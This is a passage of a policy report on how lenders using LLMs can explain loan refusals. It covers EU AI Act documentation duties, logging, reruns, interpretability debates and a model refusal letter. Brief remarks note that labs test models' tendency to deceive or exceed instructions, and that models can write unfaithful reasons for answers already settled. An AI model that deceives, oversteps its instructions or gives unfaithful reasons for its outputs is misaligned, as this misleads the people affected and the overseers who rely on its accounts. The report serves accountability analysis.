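The lender in the Hindi case owes the applicant an explanation, but other companies may hold much of the evidence. For example, the lender may have bought its loan software from a vendor that built it on another company's LLM. The lender would have the application and the officer's decision. The vendor would have written the prompt and chosen how the software retrieves documents. The LLM's provider would have the weights and know when it last changed them. If the applicant's savings of *dedh lakh* (150,000) were recorded as 100,000, perhaps none of the three could show where the error occurred.

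The lender's own records may not help much. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but often omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the configuration or the later processing that shaped the result.

The AI Act requires several documents for different readers. The dates below apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring.

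| Document | Who prepares it | Who gets it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of contact with AI (Article 50) | Mainly the provider, through the system's design | The person using the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Notice that a high-risk system is involved in a decision (Article 26(11)) | Deployer | Affected person | 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
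| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Provider | Authorities and official assessors | 2 December 2027 |
| General-purpose model documentation (Article 53) | The model's provider | Companies that build on the model, and authorities on request | 2 August 2025, or 2027 for older models |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | The system, automatically | Provider and deployer, and authorities on request | 2 December 2027 |

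### Telling people that AI is involved

Under Article 50, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the applicant had applied through the lender's chatbot, this rule would cover the conversation. It does not cover a model that reads the file in the back office, because the applicant never interacts with it.

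Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). Such a mark might show that AI wrote the refusal letter, but not that AI recommended the refusal. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of its guidelines on Article 50 in July but left formal adoption until all translations were ready.

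This applicant needs the notice in Article 26(11), which covers high-risk systems that make decisions about people or help to make them. The officer's signature would therefore not remove the duty. The lender would only have to disclose that it used such a system, not the system's output or the reasons for it.

Until that duty applies, other laws require notice in some cases. When controllers collect personal data, the GDPR requires them to tell people about automated decisions covered by Article 22. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant if it used automated processing in the assessment. A rejected job applicant would probably get neither notice if a recruiter had also read their file properly.

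### What the provider must tell the deployer

The instructions for use are the main document a deployer receives. Article 13 requires them to cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. They must also explain how to interpret the output and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

Two of the requirements directly concern explanations, but both are qualified. The provider must describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose software offers no explanations might have little to write. The provider must also report performance for specific groups of people "when appropriate". The article does not mention language, so a provider could argue that one overall figure is enough.

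An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance in one language. Suppose a vendor tests its software on 4,900 English loan applications and 100 Hindi ones, and the software makes 343 errors in English and 25 in Hindi. The vendor could truthfully report an accuracy of 92.6%, although the software was right on only 75% of the Hindi applications. A lender with Hindi-speaking customers would need the accuracy for each language and the number of applications tested in each.

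The technical documentation is much fuller. Annex IV requires it to describe the system's general logic, main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. It must also cover the training data, any models the provider took from other companies, and the provider's tests, including those for discriminatory effects. Someone responsible must date and sign the test reports. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years.

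However, the Act does not entitle the lender or the applicant to see this documentation, because it is meant to help authorities and assessors check compliance. An applicant who suspects discrimination may have more success through an equality body. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, for documents it needs for its work. The authority must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary.

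The Act lets small and medium-sized providers supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission has to design. The amendments extend this option to "small mid-cap" companies, which Reed Smith describes as having fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million. Many vendors of loan software are probably small enough to qualify, so how much they document will depend heavily on how much detail the form requires.

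### When the lender becomes the provider

A lender that turns a general-purpose AI system into a tool for assessing borrowers may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It would then have to write the system's technical documentation, even though it did not build the main component.

The July amendments specify that the original provider must, where relevant, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. Breaches can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

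But the original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms of service might be enough. A lender that ignored that sentence would take on all the duties of a provider but have no legal right to the evidence it needed to fulfil them.

A vendor that builds loan software on another company's LLM is in a somewhat better position, because the two companies must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Free, open-source components are exempt from this requirement unless they are general-purpose models. It is hard to see how such an agreement would work for a model that anyone can download, since its developer may not know who is using it.

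The EU has postponed the part of the Act that contains all of these duties between companies, so a lender buying software in December 2026 has to obtain the same help through its contract.

### The form for general-purpose models

Rules on documenting the LLM itself already apply. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to inform companies that build on their models. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Open-source models are largely exempt unless they are among the most powerful.

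The EU's voluntary code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form. The form covers the model's name, version history and size, the kinds of input and output it handles, its licence and intended uses, how it was trained and on what data, and the computing power and energy used. Each entry is marked as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or the companies building on the model. Those companies can request further information they need for compliance, and a provider that has signed the code should normally answer within 14 days.

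The form is useful to the vendor of the loan software, but the lender, as a deployer, has no automatic right to it. Even a complete form could not explain an individual refusal, because it describes the model in general. It may broadly describe the languages covered by the training data, but it does not require test results for each language.

### From model cards to system cards

These forms come from two research proposals. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, which would record why a dataset was collected, what it contained and what it was suitable for. Annex IV also uses the word "datasheets" for its description of training data. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses and its test results, reported separately for different groups and conditions. A model card for the lender's software would therefore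 have separate rows for Hindi and English.

Leading laboratories now publish longer documents, often called system cards, when they release a model. Those from Anthropic and OpenAI can exceed 100 pages. Much of the text covers tests of the model's abilities, its potential for misuse in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and its tendency to deceive or exceed its instructions. The cards include much less detail about training data. They also don't include tests on a lender's applications, which the lender is responsible for running.

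Results by language usually come from general-knowledge exams, and a model card may give only an average, which could hide a weak result in one language. The exams don't measure whether the reasons a model gives in Hindi are faithful. A lender can use these figures to rule out a model that does badly in a language its customers use, but not to show that a model's decisions and explanations are sound.

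### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score in this latest edition was 40.69.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

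In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI received no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba published the weights of their main models but averaged only 30, so publishing weights did not guarantee openness about the rest.

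The average score was 58 in 2024, but the researchers changed the questions in 2025 and made several of them harder, so the fall exaggerates how much companies cut back. Part of the fall was real. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training. The scores are also a year old and cover models such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

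For a lender, a few of the questions matter more than the total, including whether the company has a public change log, has a policy for naming and retiring versions, breaks down its training data by language, and discloses quantization. Quantization stores the weights with less precision to make the model cheaper to run, and it can change some outputs even though the model keeps the same name.

None of the index's 100 questions is specifically about test results by language, so a company could get full marks without publishing any test results for Hindi. The index also measures only public information, and a large customer may be able to get more under a confidential contract. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, so customers' demands may affect how much companies disclose.

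### Standards for explanations and records

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, is the most directly relevant technical standard. It describes methods for explaining AI systems throughout their life cycle, from design to retirement, and matches them to the aims of groups such as developers, users and regulators. It is guidance and sets no minimum for faithfulness, so a vendor could follow it carefully and still supply explanations that fail the tests described earlier.

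ISO/IEC 12792 provides a common vocabulary for the information organisations disclose about AI systems. Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers how they manage AI, not whether a particular model's explanations are accurate.

European standards will carry more legal weight. Once the EU lists a standard for the AI Act in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider following it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Their draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. A vendor that advertises compliance with a draft may be well prepared, but following a draft does not give it the legal presumption.

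### The United States is dropping its rule for medical software

Since January 2025, American hospitals have had a documentation rule of this kind for predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, that developers supply as part of certified health-record software. According to the US health department (HHS, 2023), certified software supported the care given by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors.

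Developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool. These covered who built and funded it, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, how well it worked and how the developer would monitor it. They also covered whether the tool used a patient's race or language as an input. Developers also had to manage each tool's risks.

On 26 October 2026, the government finalised a rule that removes both requirements. The change takes effect on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), so the old duties apply for about three more weeks. The health department's technology office, ONC, had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14, but it still drops the information on AI.

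ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that other rules dealt with safety and discrimination. Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some replied that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and check software, rather than doctors at the bedside.

Their reply is convincing. A doctor treating a patient with suspected sepsis has no time to study a training dataset, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the alert does have time. If doctors rarely used the information at the bedside, that would be a good reason to simplify what they see, but not to stop collecting it.

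The change may also make other duties harder to fulfil. A federal rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act still requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race or national origin, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Hospitals will now have to get the information they need for this from vendors by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably manage this more easily than a small clinic.

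The EU AI Act's documentation duties are due to apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2028. The Commission may limit these duties before then where device law already provides equal protection.

### The record of one decision

The documents discussed so far describe a system in general, but a lender explaining one refusal needs a record of that case. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it sets out specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A credit system could arguably comply with a log containing little more than times and error messages.

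To reconstruct what happened to the Hindi application, the lender would need at least the following:

| Item | What to keep | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier of the LLM and of the vendor's software | Whether an update preceded the refusal |
| Prompt | The full text sent to the model, including hidden instructions and the lending policy | Whether the model received the right policy |
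| Retrieved documents | Copies as they stood that day, in the order the model received them | Whether an old or wrong bank record affected the result |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level, length limits, thresholds and filters | Whether the software cut off the last pages |
| Output | The original text and any scores or reasoning the provider returned | Whether later processing changed the recommendation |
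| Language | The language and script of the application, the output and, if known, the reasoning | Whether refusals differ between languages |
| Translation | The original and translated text, and who or what translated it | Whether *dedh lakh* became 100,000 in translation |
| Human edits | What the officer saw and changed, when, and the final decision with reasons | Whether anyone really reviewed the case |

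The lender may not be able to obtain all of this. The vendor may treat its prompt as a trade secret, and the LLM's provider may add instructions that even the vendor cannot see. The vendor could store the missing parts under a case number and release them to a court or regulator, but only if the contract already requires this when the dispute arises.

The record must keep the model's recommendation separate from the final decision. A Medicare pilot in the United States, for example, uses AI to help decide whether the programme will pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that 84% had approval after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). A record of only the final decisions would have shown the 84% approval rate, but not how often clinicians overturned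 the AI's recommendation.

Lenders must also decide how long to keep the record. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs, though banks must also follow the record-keeping rules in financial law. US lenders must generally keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying them of the decision. A complete record contains a lot of personal data, so under the GDPR a lender cannot keep it indefinitely in case it is needed. The lender can usually justify keeping it for as long as the applicant could bring a claim.

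### Why running the prompt again may not work

Saving the prompt is not enough, because running it again after an applicant complains may produce a different output. Chance and rounding can change an output even when nothing else has changed, and other things usually have. The provider may have updated the model, replaced it under the same product name, or started serving a more heavily quantized version. The service may insert the current date into the prompt. The vendor's software may retrieve a bank record that someone has since corrected, or apply a new threshold to the model's score.

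A single rerun is therefore weak evidence either way, but repeated runs can show more. Suppose the lender ran the application 20 times on the day of the decision and the model refused it 12 times. A year later, the model refuses it only twice in 20 runs. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap that large only about twice in 1,000 attempts, so something in the system has almost certainly changed. The lender can make this comparison only if it has the results from the original day.

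Even a perfect replay would confirm only what the model wrote, not why it wrote it. Testing whether the home district or the language caused the refusal requires the same version of the model, which the provider may have retired by the time a dispute reaches court. A lender that rents its model can avoid this problem by running those tests when it refuses the loan and storing the results with the case.

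## What can deployers and regulators reasonably require?

No current method can list every reason behind an LLM's recommendation. Some critics conclude that organisations should keep such models out of serious decisions. Others want the law to require a different kind of explanation, or only roughly what people accept from a human official. The lender in the Hindi case would write a different letter under each view, and under the strictest it could not have let the model recommend a refusal.

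### Using only models that people can read

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged organisations to use interpretable models, such as short scorecards or lists of rules, for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box models. Rudin argued that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong for some cases, because an explanation that was always right could replace the model. Rudin also disputed that complicated models are more accurate, since simple models often do about as well on tables of meaningful facts. For example, a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program that some US courts use.

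*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites ten works, including Rudin's, that advise against using explanation methods in high-stakes settings.

However, Rudin's case is strongest for data in tables, and a scorecard can't process a letter in Hindi. The lender could instead use an LLM to fill in a form from the letter with the applicant's income, repayments, savings and years in the job, and then use a scorecard to make the recommendation. The applicant could check each entry, and the misread savings would appear as a wrong number that anyone who reads Hindi could correct. The lender would still have to test whether the LLM misreads Hindi letters more often than English ones. It would also lose information that doesn't fit the form, such as an explanation that the missed payments happened during a hospital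 stay, unless an officer considered it separately.

Rudin also suggested a milder rule, under which an organisation that wants to use a black box must report how accurate an interpretable model would be. This seems fair, because if the scorecard predicts repayment about as well as the LLM, the lender has little reason to accept a recommendation it cannot fully explain.

What deployers and regulators can reasonably require may depend on the field. In *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, Porębski observes that nobody has yet described how explainable the tools that assist judges should be, and asks which branches of law need interpretable models.

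### Asking for a justification

Górski thinks the lender should justify its decision instead of describing the model's calculation. He compares the lender to a judge who consults an expert. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but a judge still cannot justify a ruling just by citing the expert's conclusion. Górski thinks a lender likewise cannot justify a refusal just by citing a score.

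Two of Górski's examples show the value and limits of requiring a justification for each decision. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, opaque risk scores contributed to discrimination against families, and officials relied on the scores without further insight into them. A duty to justify each decision might have forced someone to look at the facts. In the American case *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the courts accepted that the COMPAS risk-scoring tool could remain secret because the decision had a separate rationale. The defendant could contest that rationale, but it could not show how much the score had influenced the judge.

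Górski thinks LLMs could draft justifications from the facts of the case and the results of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented content. Such rules would keep the letter consistent with the lender's policy, but they would not show that the decision was based on that policy.

The lender can check that by applying the stated reason to other applicants. Suppose it refuses the applicant because repayments would exceed 40% of income. If it approved 30 of 100 English-language applications above that limit and none of 40 Hindi ones, the letter would be misleading even if every figure in it were correct. A justification therefore needs evidence about the lender's other decisions. *How should an explanation be?*, a study of European requirements, similarly treats explainability and justifiability as two linked demands.

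### Do explanation rights mislead people?

*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) argues that these rights reassure people without protecting them. A legal explanation has to identify the causes of a decision and show that they were good reasons for it. The paper argues that most machine-learning systems cannot meaningfully provide either the causes or the justification, and that counterfactuals do not supply them. It proposes a four-part test, the "legitimacy bridge", to tie transparency to justification. It accepts that explanations can help auditors.

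The paper is right that a counterfactual doesn't show whether the lender was entitled to count a fact against the applicant. But an explanation can be useful without settling that question, because it can reveal a wrong figure or give the applicant grounds for a discrimination complaint.

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, defend explanation rights in roughly the same way, basing them on the values that contesting a decision serves. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in the courts, adds that trade secrets and security concerns could block an explanation once a dispute begins. It therefore recommends that courts take technical and organisational measures while a system is still being developed. A lender can do the equivalent through its contract with the vendor. However, both works concern courts, which have a stronger duty to hear people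 than a private lender does. There is also little firm evidence about the results of explanations. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review, describes the links between explanations, people's perceptions and real-world outcomes as still unclear.

Even a correct explanation can mislead if it does not state its limits. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank, whose lender advises raising the balance to $14,000. The applicant plans to earn more and save the money over two years. This plan assumes that the advice will still hold at a higher income and at age 34, but both assumptions may be false for a complicated model. Günther and colleagues prove that people can learn nothing reliable about the model's behaviour from a counterfactual that fails under small changes both to the applicant's data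 and to the suggested alternative.

One proposed remedy is an "explanation card", which makes the organisation itself state the limits of its explanations. In an example based on a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card advises an applicant to raise their savings to 100 Deutschmarks, but adds that the advice holds only if they do not open a checking account. It also warns that a new job or another dependant could change the result. The strange condition about the checking account could prompt the lender to look for a fault in the model.

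Günther and colleagues could calculate those limits because they had access to the tree's decision boundary. A lender using an LLM can only test selected changes, such as adding two years to an applicant's age or raising their income, and report which ones it tried.

### The comparison with human decision-makers

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by a team of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, recommended holding AI, for now, to a standard of explanation similar to the one applied to people. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a blog post by the US law firm Debevoise, argues that organisations can already meet this standard for most decisions that use generative AI. The post distinguishes five things an organisation might explain: the process, the design of the system, the data, the model's inner workings, and the main factors behind the decision. US lending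 law requires the main factors but not the inner workings. Loan officers could not describe the inner workings of their own decisions either, and may not know how much their general view of the economy affected a refusal.

Psychologists have found that people misreport their reasons for even simple choices. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

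The comparison is fair for the inner workings but less convincing for the main factors, which are what a refused applicant needs. In their example of a tool that scores CVs, the lawyers suppose that the machine could identify the two factors that weighed most. Yet they also warn that an LLM's own account of its output "almost certainly won't be accurate". This warning is probably too pessimistic, since Mayne and colleagues found that such accounts help to predict a model's answers, but it does mean that the lender has to find the main factors by experiment rather than just ask the model for them.

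A loan officer is also easier to hold to account than an LLM, which matters to applicants. A tribunal can ask the officer whether they read page 4, check the answer against notes and colleagues' evidence, and punish a lie. An LLM can answer questions too, but it generates a new answer each time and faces no penalty for a false one. The lender is liable in both cases, but the threat of punishment gives the officer a personal reason to be careful.

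A biased model can also affect more applicants than a biased officer. Suppose 50 officers each handle 200 applications a year. An officer who marks people down for writing in Hindi can affect at most 200 of the 10,000 applications, and comparison with the other 49 officers' decisions might expose the problem. If one model handled all 10,000, the same fault would affect every application in Hindi, and there would be no other officers' decisions to compare.

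In one respect, the model is easier to hold to account than an officer, because the lender can give it the same application 20 times with only the district changed. An officer would remember the file. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) point out that the law does not require equal treatment of people and machines. They argue that the law can demand better explanations of algorithmic decisions if these are technically feasible. This is the more persuasive view, at least for testing. If a lender can cheaply check whether language changes the model's result, the fact that nobody could run the same check on an officer is not a good reason to skip it.

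Fresz and colleagues also examine a rule that Germany's Federal Court of Justice set in 2011 for company directors who rely on an expert. They must choose an independent and qualified expert, provide all the relevant information, and check the plausibility of the advice. Some scholars think directors can check plausibility by comparing the advice with their own knowledge of the market, so an AI system would not need to be explainable. Fresz and colleagues reply that directors must also examine the expert's report for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions. Although the rule protects companies rather than loan applicants, it is a good test of the loan officer's role, and the officer in the Hindi case would fail it.

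Existing explanation methods only partly help with such a check, because most do not guarantee a correct account of the model. Fresz and colleagues suggest using several methods, but warn that agreement among them does not prove the explanations correct. They also doubt that a counterfactual alone is enough for someone who wants to object. The CJEU was later more lenient on this point in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

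### What practitioners report

In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) asked people who work with the AI Act what obstacles they face. They contacted 50 experts in Europe and interviewed the eight who were interested, including consultants, a data engineer and two explainability researchers.

The main complaint was that the Act is vague. It does not define what counts as transparent or interpretable, and several participants expected companies to respond with superficial explanations, written only to show compliance. They also thought that many organisations lacked the skills to use explanation tools, and that most users would find tools like SHAP too technical. They suggested rules for each sector, explanations designed around the people who use them, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test their approach under supervision.

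Two participants also described a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, which Rudin considers largely a myth for tabular data. Interviews cannot settle that dispute, but a lender can compare the accuracy of interpretable and less interpretable models on its own past loans.

Dhaini and colleagues interviewed eight people, only one of them from outside the private sector, and none took part as a refused applicant. Such a sample cannot represent the whole field. The interviews ended in March 2025, before the EU postponed the Act's main duties, but the concern about vagueness remains relevant because the European standards that should fill in the detail are still unfinished.

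### Which demands can a lender meet?

A precise demand that nobody can meet could lead to box-ticking as easily as a vague one. If a regulator required proof of the model's true reasoning, a lender could have the model write something that looked like proof. The table therefore separates what a lender can do alone, what it needs a vendor for, and what no method can yet deliver. It assumes the lender rents its model.

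| Demand | Can the lender meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what the AI system did and what each person did | Now | The lender runs the procedure and can record it |
| Give the applicant the facts it used, in a language they read | Now | The lender has the application, and a Hindi reader can check the entries |
| Name the rule behind the refusal and show that it applies to everyone | Now | The lender sets the policy and holds its past decisions |
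| Test whether the cited facts, the language or the district change the recommendation | Now | The lender only has to rerun altered applications |
| Have someone who can read the file review it, with power to overturn the refusal | Now | This takes staff and money but no new technology |
| Report how well a scorecard would predict repayment | Now | The lender has records of past loans |
| Repeat the tests a year later on the same model | With the vendor's help | The provider may have changed or retired the model |
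| Produce the full prompt and the retrieved documents | With the vendor's help | The vendor may hold them and treat them as secret |
| Produce the model's full written reasoning | With the vendor's help | Several providers return only a summary |
| Give an auditor evidence from inside the model | With the vendor's help | The analysis needs the weights, and covers only part of the calculation |
| List every reason for an LLM's recommendation | No current method | Tests cover only the changes someone thought to try |
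| Prove that the written reasoning produced the recommendation | No current method | Models can leave out influences and write reasons for an answer they have already settled on |
| Certify that the model treats nobody unfairly | No current method | Tests can find unfair treatment but cannot cover every possible application |

A lender that has the expertise and runs an open-weight model on its own computers could meet most of the demands in the middle group without outside help. For the others, a regulator could require the lender to secure the vendor's help by contract before using the model. If the vendor refused, the lender would have a reason to choose another product, but the refusal would not excuse an incomplete explanation.

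The lender can also compare the explanations themselves. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures of whether a model writes shorter, more negative or less specific explanations for minority groups. These measures don't require access to the model's internals. A lender could use similar ones to compare its Hindi and English letters, allowing for normal differences between the languages.

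Demands that no method can meet still affect how deployers should use LLMs. A US lender, for example, cannot be sure that its experiments have found every principal reason it must disclose. It is safer to let a scorecard or a person decide on stated grounds and to use the LLM to read and organise the file. If the only basis for a refusal is an LLM's overall assessment, the lender probably should not refuse.

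### A letter the lender could defend

Suppose the applicant asked for a loan of ₹200,000 and has now asked why the lender refused. The lender would write in Hindi, but the following is in English. The lender's records and rules support this part:

> We refused your application because your monthly repayments would be 47.5% of your income. Our limit is 40%, and we have made no exceptions to it this year. We used an income of ₹40,000, existing repayments of ₹13,000 and a new instalment of ₹6,000. We have recorded your savings as ₹150,000. Please tell us if any of these figures is wrong. An AI system read your application and recommended refusal. The officer who agreed with it does not read Hindi and saw only a short English summary, which wrongly gave your savings as ₹100,000. After you asked for our reasons, Meera Joshi, who reads Hindi and can overturn refusals, read your full application,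 corrected the savings figure and applied the limit again.

The next part rests on tests:

> On 3 December we ran your corrected application through the same version of the system 20 times, and it recommended refusal 19 times. For a loan of ₹100,000, which would bring your repayments down to 40% of your income, it recommended refusal once in 20 runs. We also tried the original amount with an English translation (18 refusals in 20 runs) and with a different home district (19 in 20).

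The lender then has to admit what it does not know:

> We cannot identify everything that influenced the system's recommendation. Our tests were too small to rule out that your language or district affected it. If you apply for ₹100,000 by 31 March 2027 and the figures above have not changed, we will approve the loan. You may also send us more information or ask for another review.

The lender must not claim that the system refused because of the repayments alone, or that language and district played no part. Twenty runs could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points. The high repayments might also have been enough on their own to cause a refusal, which would hide any effect of the district. The runs with the smaller loan are more informative, because they kept the Hindi text and the real district and the system still recommended approval 19 times.

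That run also guards against the problem Arunkumar V found, in which people follow the advice and then meet a second obstacle. But no test can guarantee what the model will recommend later, so the lender's offer to approve the smaller loan is a promise, not a prediction about the model.

The letter is defensible mainly because the lender has a clear limit, applies it to everyone, and had a competent person check the file. A lender with no such limit could not repair the decision by writing a better letter. An LLM could, however, easily write this one:

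> Thank you for your application. Our system assessed your finances and determined that you do not currently meet our lending criteria. The main factors included your overall level of debt and your financial stability. We encourage you to improve your credit and would be glad to consider a future application.

This version is polite and easy to read, and the applicant's debts are in fact high. But it contains no figure the applicant could correct, does not mention that the first officer could not read the application, and gives untested advice. The lender could send it to almost anyone it refuses. A regulator could check for such letters by removing the names from ten and asking a loan officer to match each to its file.
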